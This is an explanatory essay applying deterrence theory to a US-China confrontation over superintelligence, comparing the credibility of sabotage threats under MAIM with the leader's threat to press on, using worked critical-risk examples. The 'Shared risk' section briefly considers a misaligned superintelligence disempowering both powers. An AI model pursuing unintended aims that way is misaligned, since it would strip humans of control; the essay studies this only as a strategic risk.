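# Balance of resolve between the leading and the trailing AI power

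## The two threats, and why stakes affect whether they are believed

In deterrence theory, the study of how states use threats to influence one another, the balance of resolve refers to which of two opponents will bear more risk over a dispute. Cold War strategists developed the idea to explain nuclear crises, in which each side could destroy the other and neither could win a war in any ordinary sense. The same reasoning now applies to artificial intelligence, because the United States and China are competing to build systems that might let one of them dominate the other.

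The United States is the leading AI power by a matter of months, and China is the trailing power, though well able to harm the US project. A gap of months matters to defence ministries here, as it would not in most industries, because AI development may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across a wide range of tasks, and to superintelligence, which is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, describes how a small lead could grow. If AI systems took over AI research and sped it up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would equal about five years at the old pace. The paper calls the possible prize a "strategic monopoly".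 Others call it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could stop its holder from getting what it wants.

### What each side can threaten

The trailing power can threaten sabotage, warning that it will disable the leader's AI project unless the leader stops or slows it. This demands that the leader give up, at least for a while, something it is already doing and expects to gain from. The consequences for Beijing of following through depend on the method. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They think some of the lower rungs would do little diplomatic damage. Near the top, though, the trailing power would be attacking the territory of a nuclear-armed state and risking retaliation.

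The leader threatens to press on to keep its lead and to retaliate if the trailing power sabotages its project. It demands that the trailing power leave the project alone and accept being second. Pressing on is risky because a state in a hurry may lose control of what it builds, and retaliating could mean war with China. Published proposals have mostly been about pressing on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that such a plan assumes rivals will acquiesce. The leader would add the threat of retaliation to make them do so.

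Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the fullest statement of the sabotage threat. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it in March 2025 and modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. They argue that a rival's AI project endangers a state's survival whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps control and uses it to dominate, so they expect the endangered state to sabotage the project before it nears completion. They also think the sabotage would succeed, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They conclude that MAIM is already the default and needs no treaty, only that both powers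 recognise their situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes a consumer service for a bid for dominance.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are less sure that it would hold. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and interfere with it. They rate the risk of war as high both in a world of sabotage threats and in one where the United States runs a national project and tries to control AI development everywhere.

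Strategists also distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word compellence in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, explains the difference with two cars. If I park across your path, I need only sit there, and you decide whether to collide. If you want to make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop, and I have to notice in time.

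By that test the leader's threat is mainly deterrence, since Beijing can comply by doing nothing. The sabotage threat is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues call it deterrence, and it would be if it were aimed at a project that nobody had begun. But American companies are already training increasingly powerful systems, and Schelling observed that a threat to end something already under way has "some of the character of a compellent threat". The distinction matters because strategists generally think compellence is harder to achieve.

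Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes he will be safe if he stands still, and the same condition applies to both threats here. The trailing power would have to persuade Washington that it would leave a slower project alone. The leader would have to persuade Beijing that a China which refrained from sabotage had nothing to fear from the finished AI. The leader's promise looks harder to make, because a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could break its word at will and has no obvious way to bind itself beforehand. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

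### Why a side with more to lose is easier to believe

A threat's credibility is how likely the other side thinks it is that the threatener will follow through. Both AI threats are less credible because following through would also harm the side that made them, and both sides know this.

The strategist Daniel Ellsberg had put that weakness at the centre of a lecture on coercion in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the published reprint, sets up a small game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish. Punishing normally leaves the threatener worse off, so a threat is a little implausible from the start, and the threatener has to make it plausible enough. Ellsberg listed four ways of doing so. The threatener can make a binding commitment to punish, put up a forfeit that is lost by backing down, leave the victim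 unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg noted Hitler managed by being irrational. The victim has to work out how likely punishment must be before complying is the better choice.

Some threats need none of these devices. Schelling began his chapter by remarking that no one seems to doubt that federal troops are available to defend California, whereas he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The troops are the same in both cases, but the United States would lose more by failing to defend California. Schelling suggested the national border as a rough, "very tentative" dividing line between threats that people believe without being told and threats that a government has to work to make believable.

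A side's stakes are how much worse off it would be if it gave way than if it got its way. When the stakes are large enough, it becomes rational to carry out even a threat that would hurt the side making it, and the opponent can work this out without a demonstration. Much of the argument over AI is about which of the two threats resembles the California example.

Nuclear weapons seemed to undermine this logic. If two states can each destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, hardly any stake is worth starting a nuclear war on purpose, so the threat to start one is hard to believe whoever makes it. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, credits Schelling with a solution, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state cannot credibly threaten to launch an all-out attack, but it can credibly take steps that raise the chance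 of one happening through accident or loss of control. The higher its stakes, the more risk it can credibly threaten to run. A crisis then resembles an auction in which the two sides bid up a shared risk until one finds it intolerable and backs down, or until both lose control of events.

Resolve is how much risk or loss each side will bear in that auction rather than give way. Powell refers readers to Robert Jervis's 1972 essay on bargaining tactics and Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's *Conflict among Nations* (1977) for fuller accounts.

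Resolve is separate from military power. A state may have more warheads than its opponent and care much less about the dispute. Schelling's example was Hungary in 1956, where Soviet troops put down a revolt and the West stayed out. He wrote that Western governments held back because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. They did not think the Soviet Union was stronger than the West or expect a war to hurt them more than the Soviets. The trailing power's resolve matters only if it can harm the leader. If it can, the classical theory gives the advantage to whichever side will run more risk, so being behind in AI does not by itself make Beijing's threat the weaker one.

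### Critical risk

A comparison of two sides' resolve needs a number for each. Suppose that a side in a confrontation can stand firm or yield, and that it values the three possible endings as follows:

- W if the other side yields;
- Y if it yields itself;
- C if the two clash.

W is the best of the three and C the worst. Let p be the chance that standing firm ends in a clash. On average, standing firm is then worth (1 − p) × W + p × C, while yielding is worth Y for certain. So the side prefers to stand firm as long as

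(1 − p) × W + p × C > Y.

Gathering the terms in p gives W − Y > p × (W − C), or

p < (W − Y) / (W − C).

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest chance of a clash at which a side still prefers standing firm to giving way. The numerator is the side's stakes, and the denominator is the difference between the side's best and worst outcomes. Powell (2003) defines resolve as the same fraction with different symbols. His earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), gave both resolve and critical risk a game-theoretic basis.

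The numbers in this base case for the AI confrontation are invented, because nobody has measured what any of these outcomes is worth to either government.

| | W (other side yields) | Y (it yields) | C (clash) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing power | 0 | −80 | −100 | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Leader | +40 | 0 | −100 | 40 / 140 = 0.29 |

If the trailing power prevails, the leader's bid stops and life goes on as before, so the trailing power's payoff is 0. Yielding means permanent subordination to a rival it can no longer resist, which is nearly as bad as a clash in the table. The leader gains something new (+40) by prevailing and returns to roughly where it was by yielding. On these figures, when the chance of a clash is between 29% and 80%, the leader would rather yield and the trailing power would rather stand firm, so the sabotage threat is the more believable of the two.

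The result depends mostly on two entries, and both are open to dispute. If a pause would let China overtake, so that the leader would lose 60 by yielding instead of nothing, the leader's critical risk rises to 100/140, or 0.71. If second place would be unpleasant but bearable, so that the trailing power would lose 30 by yielding, its critical risk drops to 0.30, level with the leader's in the base case.

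The formula's main attraction is that it doesn't weigh one country's dread against another's ambition, for which there is no common unit. Each fraction contains only one side's values, so the 80 and 40 in the table don't mean that Beijing cares twice as much as Washington. Multiplying all three of the trailing power's numbers by ten and adding 500 gives 500, −300 and −500, and the critical risk is 800/1000, still 0.80. The fraction measures only how far down yielding falls between a side's own best and worst outcomes. This is four-fifths of the way for the trailing power and less than a third for the leader. Both results are chances of a clash, so they can be compared even though the two sides' values have no common measure.

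The denominator of the fraction matters as much as the numerator. If the clash is four times as bad for both sides, at −400, the trailing power's critical risk falls to 0.20 and the leader's to 0.09. The trailing power will still accept more risk than the leader, but both are far more careful. A side that thinks yielding is as bad as a clash has a critical risk of 1 and will stand firm whatever the odds. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expresses roughly that attitude, and worry that it would lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Powell's account does not cover such a state, because brinkmanship requires an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in. A trailing power that truly felt this way could threaten the clash outright instead of leaving it to chance.

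### What the ratio leaves out

A critical risk of 0.80 means that an 80% chance of war is the most Beijing would accept if it were sure that doing so would make it prevail. It is not a forecast that Beijing would run that risk, because in a real crisis nobody is sure of prevailing, and each increase in danger makes the opponent only somewhat more likely to quit. Powell works an example in which each state sees a 50% chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of about 1.5%. If both know which of them is more resolute, they run no risk at all, because the less resolute one never starts, knowing that the other would accept more risk. In his model, crises come from doubt about the balance of resolve, and the ratio does not account for that doubt.

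Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, acknowledges that military power also plays almost no part in standard accounts of brinkmanship, "largely by assumption", although leaders in some crises seem to have faced a trade-off between applying more force and running more risk. When he includes this trade-off in his model, a challenger uses less force the more likely it is that the defender has the greater resolve. *Threading the Needle* (2025) makes the related argument that a limited conventional operation can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it can succeed within the challenger's chosen limits on escalation. Schram and Kenkel (2024) find that more resolved states do, broadly, take greater risks and do better. But when states can also compete at lower levels, a more resolved state may choose the less risky or less decisive measure.

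This omission is probably the most serious for AI, because sabotage is a capability of that limited kind. A trailing power that could quietly spoil a training run, with little danger of war, would not need the greater resolve to get its way, but one that could only bomb a data centre would need it badly. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards quiet sabotage and call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". If they are right, part of the case for MAIM does not depend on the balance of resolve.

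The model's other simplifications are less serious. Its three endings leave no room for a bargain, such as inspections in return for a slower pace. A single value C covers everything from a ruined training run to a nuclear exchange. Powell keeps the values fixed because letting them change makes the game much harder to analyse, although a nearly finished AI project presumably frightens a rival more than one that has just begun. The model also treats each state as a single calculating decision-maker. Pauly and McDermott, writing on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, argue that leaders' emotions bring chance into a crisis in ways that cost-benefit reasoning does not predict.

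Ellsberg also cautioned that payoffs are subjective estimates. The leader has to guess the trailing power's value for Y, so Washington will believe Beijing's sabotage threat only to the extent that it thinks Beijing regards subordination as nearly as bad as a clash.

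## The case that the trailing power is more credible

People who find the sabotage threat more believable mostly accept something like the base case. They think China would be fighting to survive as an independent power, while the United States, which is already secure, would be fighting for primacy. Governments take much greater risks to survive than to get ahead, so on this view Washington would find the danger intolerable first.

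The strength of this argument depends on how bad second place would be, and Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", the leader could subdue its rivals in most disputes, but they would keep a working nuclear deterrent. With a strategic monopoly, the leader could also neutralise that deterrent, perhaps through effective missile defences or sensors that could find every submarine. The paper compares rivals in that position to the Aztecs facing the Conquistadors. The survival argument requires the prospect of a strategic monopoly, or at least a serious chance of one, because states have put up with lesser disadvantages before.

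Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two cases in which people considered extreme measures to stop a rising rival. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither idea led to an attack. The cases are decent evidence that people consider preventive action when they fear a rival's rise, but weak evidence that governments carry it out.

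In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM, including RAND researchers who called the sabotage threat "unilateral and coercive". They argue that those words describe the bid for dominance, and that a state sabotaging such a bid is defending itself and trying to keep some balance of power. They even say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. They concede that few people see it that way yet, but expect opinion to change as officials grasp what the technology could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

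Calling sabotage self-defence does not by itself make Beijing more likely to attempt it. An attempt would be more likely if other governments accepted the description, because sabotage would then damage China's diplomatic relations less. Whether the description fits also depends on what one takes the status quo to be. If the status quo is a world without superintelligence, the leader is overturning it. But the leader's project is already under way, so Washington could equally say that the saboteur is the one disrupting the status quo.

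A better argument for credibility comes from their comparison of MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear retaliation cannot save a country that has already been attacked, so people have always wondered whether a government would really order it. Sabotage, if it works, removes the danger that prompted it. Beijing would still have to fear American retaliation, but it would gain something by acting, so it has less need for the methods Ellsberg listed for making threats plausible when they would be painful to carry out.

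### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks it into three premises (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) and gives his credence in each:

- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
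- If China expects that, it will act against US AI projects and set them back by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. So Delaney thinks the whole sequence will probably not happen, even though each step is more likely than not. The figures are one researcher's judgement, not based on a model or data set, but they help show where people disagree.

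He uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. He thinks China would probably see this coming, because its intelligence services watch American AI closely and even a rapid takeoff would probably last months or years. His main doubt is that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable all of China's nuclear warheads, and a few dozen surviving warheads could be enough to deter an attack. He also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Whether Beijing actually expects to be disempowered is a disputed empirical question.

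Delaney's case that China would act rests mostly on distrust of the United States, which has sometimes sought to replace governments that opposed its core interests. Most governments put their own sovereignty first. But China would fear escalation, particularly if Washington had publicly committed to retaliate, and it might expect to catch up without a fight. It is also hard to say when an AI project becomes intolerable, so the leader could advance in small steps, none of them obviously worth a crisis. Delaney does not think this last problem defeats the case. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if incursions always went unpunished.

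The premise that the United States backs down is the one that concerns the balance of resolve. By this point Beijing has acted, both governments are in a dangerous confrontation, and the outcome depends on which will tolerate more danger. Delaney expects Washington to yield mainly because, in the terms of the base case, the leader loses little by yielding. The American public does not treat a decisive strategic advantage as a priority, but it would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. A future in which both countries survive as major powers would satisfy most American objectives. He also expects that a China frightened enough to attack would agree to limit its own AI work, so Washington would be slowing down alongside its rival rather than being overtaken.

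Delaney gives several reasons for doubt. Hawks might treat any concession as submission, regardless of the national interest. American leaders might reason, as offensive realism predicts, that a state is safest when it has as much power as possible, and decide that dominance was worth some risk of war. They might think Beijing was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. Or they might continue AI development in better-protected facilities despite the attacks. This last possibility concerns China's capability more than either side's resolve, and Delaney replies that protection would take time and money, which might let China catch up anyway. He also argues that China could show it was not bluffing by climbing the escalation ladder gradually. Washington could also save face by saying that it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns.

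The 25% is quite sensitive to this premise, because Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce American response. If Washington looks 90% likely to yield, and this raises the chance of Chinese action to 80%, the product becomes 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. If Washington looks only 30% likely to yield, and the chance of Chinese action falls to 40%, the product is about 8%. These inputs are invented, but China's expectations of disempowerment are the same in both cases, so the whole range from 8% to 50% comes from beliefs about resolve.

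The estimate also leaves out the cases where the threat works best. Delaney counts the premise about Chinese action as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If Washington believed the threat and never raced, there would be no attacks to count. He recognises that the best American strategy might then be not to race, at least visibly, but his multiplication does not account for this.

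### Why a promise of good behaviour may not be enough

Beijing would not necessarily object to American superintelligence itself. Delaney's essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* observes that if the United States could guarantee to leave other countries alone and share the new wealth, those countries should find this far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. But such a guarantee is hard to make credible, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the loss of trade and military cooperation that normally follows a broken promise.

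This is the commitment problem, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how it can produce a war that both sides would rather avoid. In Powell's model of brinkmanship, crises come from doubt about which side is more resolved. Fearon's two states know each other's strength and motives perfectly, and there are peaceful settlements that both prefer to fighting. But one of them is about to become stronger, and nothing can stop it from demanding better terms once it has. The other may therefore fight while it still has a chance because, in Fearon's account, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it never expects an invasion. China could be in a similar position, since a leading power with superintelligence might be able to dictate terms without fighting.

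Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when this happens. Two states divide a stream of benefits, period after period. Either can start a war, after which the winner keeps everything that is left for good. Let d be the share of the benefits that war destroys, and let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning if the other waits. When both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to attack now if

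Δ × (1 − d) > d.

Suppose the benefits are worth 100, the leader has a 50% chance of winning a war today, superintelligence would raise that to 95%, and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. If the trailing power fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning 80, which is worth 40. If it waits, the leader can expect 95% of 80, or 76, from a war and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves 24. So the trailing power attacks. The formula gives the same result, because 0.45 × 0.8 is 0.36, which is more than 0.2. Both powers would do better with an even split, which gives each 50 instead of the 40 it expects from fighting now, but the leader can't be held to it.

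The attack stops being worthwhile with the same 45-point shift once war would destroy more than about 31% of the benefits. It also stops being worthwhile if the shift is gradual. If the leader's chances rose by only five points at a time, each step would give 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, far below the 0.2 needed, and the two sides could keep adjusting their bargain peacefully. Much therefore depends on whether AI systems take over AI research completely, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion.

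Whether the condition rules out a preventive nuclear war depends on Powell's assumption that war would be just as destructive after the shift as before it, which may not hold for superintelligence. Under this assumption, the inequality never holds when war would destroy half or more of the benefits, since Δ cannot be more than 1. Even a dominant state will give up something to avoid war, so its subordinate keeps a share. Delaney separates a decisive strategic advantage, with which the leader is almost sure to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would get its way while losing almost nothing. If the leader's advantage were overwhelming, it would have no reason to concede anything. In the example, waiting would then leave the trailing power with 5 instead of 24, and attacking now would be better unless the war destroyed more than 90% of the benefits.

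So the strongest form of preventive motive requires Beijing to expect a leader that could crush it while suffering almost no damage. If Beijing expects to remain able to do serious damage, the condition supports limited sabotage much more readily than general war. Sabotage fits the model imperfectly, because war in Powell's model settles the matter permanently, while a damaged AI project can start again, perhaps behind better defences. The trailing power might have to repeat the attack every year or two to get the same result, risking retaliation each time.

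### Why weaker states resist

Although the United States is the stronger power, it is not safe to assume that China would give way in the end. Historically, states have usually aimed their compellent threats at considerably weaker opponents, and the threats have often failed. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath’s Curse*, suggests that the weaker state resists to protect its reputation. Giving in once may invite further demands, so it stands to lose more by conceding than just what the stronger state has asked for. Fearon offers Finland's war against the Soviet Union as a possible example of a small country fighting a war it expects to lose in order to show that it is hard to subjugate.

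In Sechser's model, the strong state can get even a target that cares about its reputation to comply by asking for less or offering compensation for the lost reputation. But the strong state's military power can make it harder for it to know how much compensation is enough. For AI, this suggests that an American threat to punish sabotage would work better if Washington also offered Beijing something, such as access to the benefits of American AI or limits on how Washington would use it.

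The argument applies to AI only in part. Sechser writes about compellence, whereas the leader's threat is mainly deterrence. China is also much closer to the United States in strength than the typical target of such threats. And a reputation for toughness is useful only if there will be later disputes. If the leader's victory would be total and permanent, China would have little future bargaining to protect and would resist to keep its independence. Reputation therefore adds most to China's resolve when second place would be bad but survivable, which is also when the survival argument is weakest.

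The United States also has a reputation to protect. Fearon notes that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. If the United States stopped its AI project under attack, China and others might conclude that sabotage works. The leader would then lose something by yielding, whereas the base case assumes it loses nothing.

### Could the leader bind itself?

If China's resolve comes from fear of what the leader would do after winning, the leader could try to remove that fear. It would need to pair its threat with a believable assurance, but *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that power strengthens a state's threats and undermines its assurances. The paper concludes that powerful states have to cultivate a reputation for restraint. Superintelligence would be an extreme case, since the leader would be asking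 China to trust it with more power than any state has ever had.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, have made the most detailed attempt to work out how the United States might show China that it would be restrained. They object that Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, without considering whether the rival could earn some trust. In Patell and Guest's model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive. China cannot tell which, and must decide whether to attack before the leader gains its advantage. The leader can make a promise that would be damaging to break, such as a public commitment, since breaking it would embarrass the leader at home and abroad.

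The promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 40 and the penalty is 10, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits until it is strong, then breaks its word and gains 30 overall. With a penalty of 40 or more, it has no reason to break its word. China's safety then depends entirely on the penalty, because the promise does not reveal which kind of leader it faces. In the basic model, both kinds would make the promise to avoid an attack.

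Setting a large enough penalty for breaking a promise is difficult, because superintelligence could make the prize enormous and today's penalties trivial. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries may no longer be able to. Making a large sacrifice in advance does not help either, because an aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and would be just as willing to make it. Patell and Guest also point out that a country's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the ones already there. Beijing could therefore fear a future president even if it believed the current one.

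Some of their other proposals try to make abuse impossible or to punish it automatically:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that describe how American AI systems should behave, so that the systems would refuse to help conquer anyone. Nobody can yet make AI systems follow such rules reliably, and China would need to verify both that the known systems complied and that there were no secret ones.
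- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise, although a sufficiently powerful America might take them back by force.
- Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure China only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors.
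- A mechanism could automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. A false alarm could then be disastrous for the United States.

Even a system that reliably refused to help with conquest might design its successor without that rule. Delaney suggests making each AI block attempts to build an unrestricted one, but he doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much. Patell and Guest add that locking in an AI's goals could be dangerous, because people may need to correct them later. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more ambitious mechanisms today. They also admit that the measures would probably not fully reassure China if it were certain of both American dominance and American hostility.

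But Washington may not need to reassure Beijing completely. China may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy Chinese sovereignty. It may also think it will catch up eventually. In the base case, yielding is worth −80 to the trailing power. Suppose yielding is worth −80 if the leader abuses its position and −10 if the leader is restrained. If Beijing sees a 50% chance of abuse, yielding is worth −45 and Beijing's critical risk falls from 0.80 to 0.45. To lower it to the leader's 0.29, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that the chance of abuse was only about 27%.

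Partial measures could therefore considerably reduce the trailing power's advantage in resolve, but they would remove it only if they were fairly convincing. Delaney also suggests that the United States might hold back without having made any commitment. Even with a decisive advantage, it might decide that confronting China was not worth the lost trade, the diverted resources and the remaining risk to its own cities. Beijing may find this plausible, but it would be relying on restraint remaining in the leader's interest, and a leader with an overwhelming advantage would have little to lose from a confrontation.

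### Shared risk

The arguments so far hold even if the leader keeps control of its AI. The risk of losing control makes going ahead less attractive to the leader and more frightening to everyone else. Delaney notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could disempower both the United States and China, which for China would be no better than American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the leader's allies would have reason for grave concern.

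Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader's project ends in loss of control, and that both sides value this at −100, the same as a clash. The leader's payoff from prevailing is now 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−100), or 12, instead of 40. Its critical risk falls from 0.29 to 12/112, or 0.11. For the trailing power, yielding is now worth 0.8 × (−80) + 0.2 × (−100), or −84, and its critical risk rises from 0.80 to 0.84. Each side's figure changes only if that side believes in the risk:

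| Who believes in the 20% risk | Leader's critical risk | Trailing power's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Only the trailing power | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Only the leader | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Most of the effect comes from the leader's belief about the danger. Beijing already regards yielding as nearly the worst outcome, so a further danger makes little difference to it. Washington has less to gain, and a risk of about 29% would make the project worthless to it even if nobody opposed it. A trailing power that wanted to improve its bargaining position might therefore do better to convince American officials that their AI was dangerous than to convince them of its own determination.

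Officials may not take the risk this seriously, or may accept it anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that governments competing over AI would tolerate a risk tens of thousands of times higher.

The calculation also assumes that the danger goes away when the leader stops. If China, or someone else, would then build the same system with the same 20% risk, yielding is worth −20 to the leader, and its critical risk rises back to 32/112, or 0.29. The trailing power's critical risk falls back to 0.80, because winning the confrontation no longer makes it safe. Shared risk therefore favours the trailing power only if Washington expects a pause to bind both countries, so the force of Beijing's threat depends partly on its willingness to limit its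 own AI.

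## The case that the leader is more credible

Few writers claim outright that Washington would outlast Beijing in a crisis over AI. Most support for that view comes from critics of MAIM. Some doubt that American leaders would find Beijing's sabotage threat credible, and others think the leaders would press on even if they did.

### Deterrence against compellence

The leader's threat is mainly deterrence, and the trailing power's is at least partly compellence. Schelling gave several reasons why compellence is harder, the first of which is that the compeller has to take the initiative. A deterrer prepares and then waits, and the opponent has to take the hostile step. A compeller often has to start doing harm and continue until the opponent gives in, so it must choose harm that it can itself tolerate for that long. Having to act first also limits how large a compeller's threat can be. A deterrer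 can threaten a punishment out of all proportion to what it is protecting, since it never has to carry out a threat that works. Someone who demands that another person move can't credibly threaten to throw a large bomb, because nobody will believe the threat until he throws it.

A demand to stop also needs a deadline long enough for the opponent to comply but short enough that it has to. Beijing would have to wait until it recognised an American bid for dominance, yet act early enough for sabotage to make a difference. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks there may be too little time between those two points, because the obvious trigger, AI systems that carry out AI research without people, would appear very late in the process. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have such systems taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty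 of time.

The trailing power must also decide how much to demand. Schelling noted that "Stop where you are" is simple, while "Go back" leaves open how far. A demand that Washington stop racing could mean anything from cancelling one training run to closing every large data centre. Schelling allowed that the problem may disappear when the activity is distinct, as with spy-plane flights, because the demand can then be to stop it entirely. Hendrycks and Khoja seek the same clarity by naming fully automated AI research as grounds for sabotage. Abecassis doubts that the line is so sharp. AI already speeds up research by degrees, and a model that is better at programming in general is probably also better at building AI.

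Assurances are also harder for a compeller to give than for a deterrer. A deterrer shows good faith every day that it doesn't shoot, but a compeller that says "move back a mile" cannot show in advance that it won't demand a second mile. Beijing would also need continuing leverage over Washington to keep it from restarting. Schelling thought that a demand for lasting good behaviour required a pledge, a hostage or a threat that the compeller could repeat. Data centres that remain open to attack could serve as the hostage, and Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

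The trailing power can avoid some of these difficulties. Schelling described a driver who slowly nudges the fender of the car in his way, ready to stop if he meets resistance and to call it an accident. Covert sabotage would work similarly. Beijing could also withhold something the leader needs. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy and refused to leave, so President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until they did. This worked without an attack and left de Gaulle to decide whether to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. But the French depended entirely on American supplies, whereas an AI project with most of its chips already installed might finish before a shortage slowed it.

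The leader may also be more credible because it is defending something it already has. A review of political scientist Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* summarises his view that the status quo is easier to maintain when both sides have nuclear weapons, because neither can safely force a change on the other and people generally take greater risks to keep something than to acquire it. If Washington sees its AI lead as something it already has, it would likewise take greater risks to keep that lead than its rival would to gain it.

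The status quo is less clear in a race than in a border dispute, because a country must keep advancing to hold its lead. Washington would be defending its freedom to continue towards a position that no state has ever held. Beijing would be defending its present independence, which is a more familiar kind of status quo. Abecassis doubts that either government is satisfied with the status quo, since China intends to use science and technology to match or surpass the United States, and many Americans want AI to protect Western values against a rising China.

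Current norms favour Washington. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. They argue that MAIM would hold only if governments came to treat the largest training runs as close to an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such a change, but until it happens, sabotage would do Beijing more diplomatic harm than racing does Washington.

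Beijing would have to make the first hostile move, which helps the leader, but both governments could sincerely say they were defending what they had. Schelling thought the distinction between deterrence and compellence might disappear anyway once fighting had started and "the situation has become fluid". He added that the original owner of a territory still has one advantage, because the old boundary shows what it wants back. In AI, neither side has such a boundary to point to.

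The base case shows how much it matters whether Washington sees itself as the defender. Suppose each government feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. If Washington thinks of superintelligence as something it might gain, a clash counts as −200 instead of −100, and its critical risk falls from 0.29 to 40/240, or 0.17. If it thinks of the finished project as already its own, stopping is a loss of 40 and a clash is a loss of 140. Doubling both gives a critical risk of 80/280, or 0.29 again. Seeing itself as the defender thus makes Washington a good deal bolder, though its critical risk is still far below Beijing's 0.80. That figure doesn't change because Beijing already sees both subordination and a clash as losses.

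### Retaliation and the fear of escalation

Beijing would also have to consider what Washington might do after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation could deter sabotage itself. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

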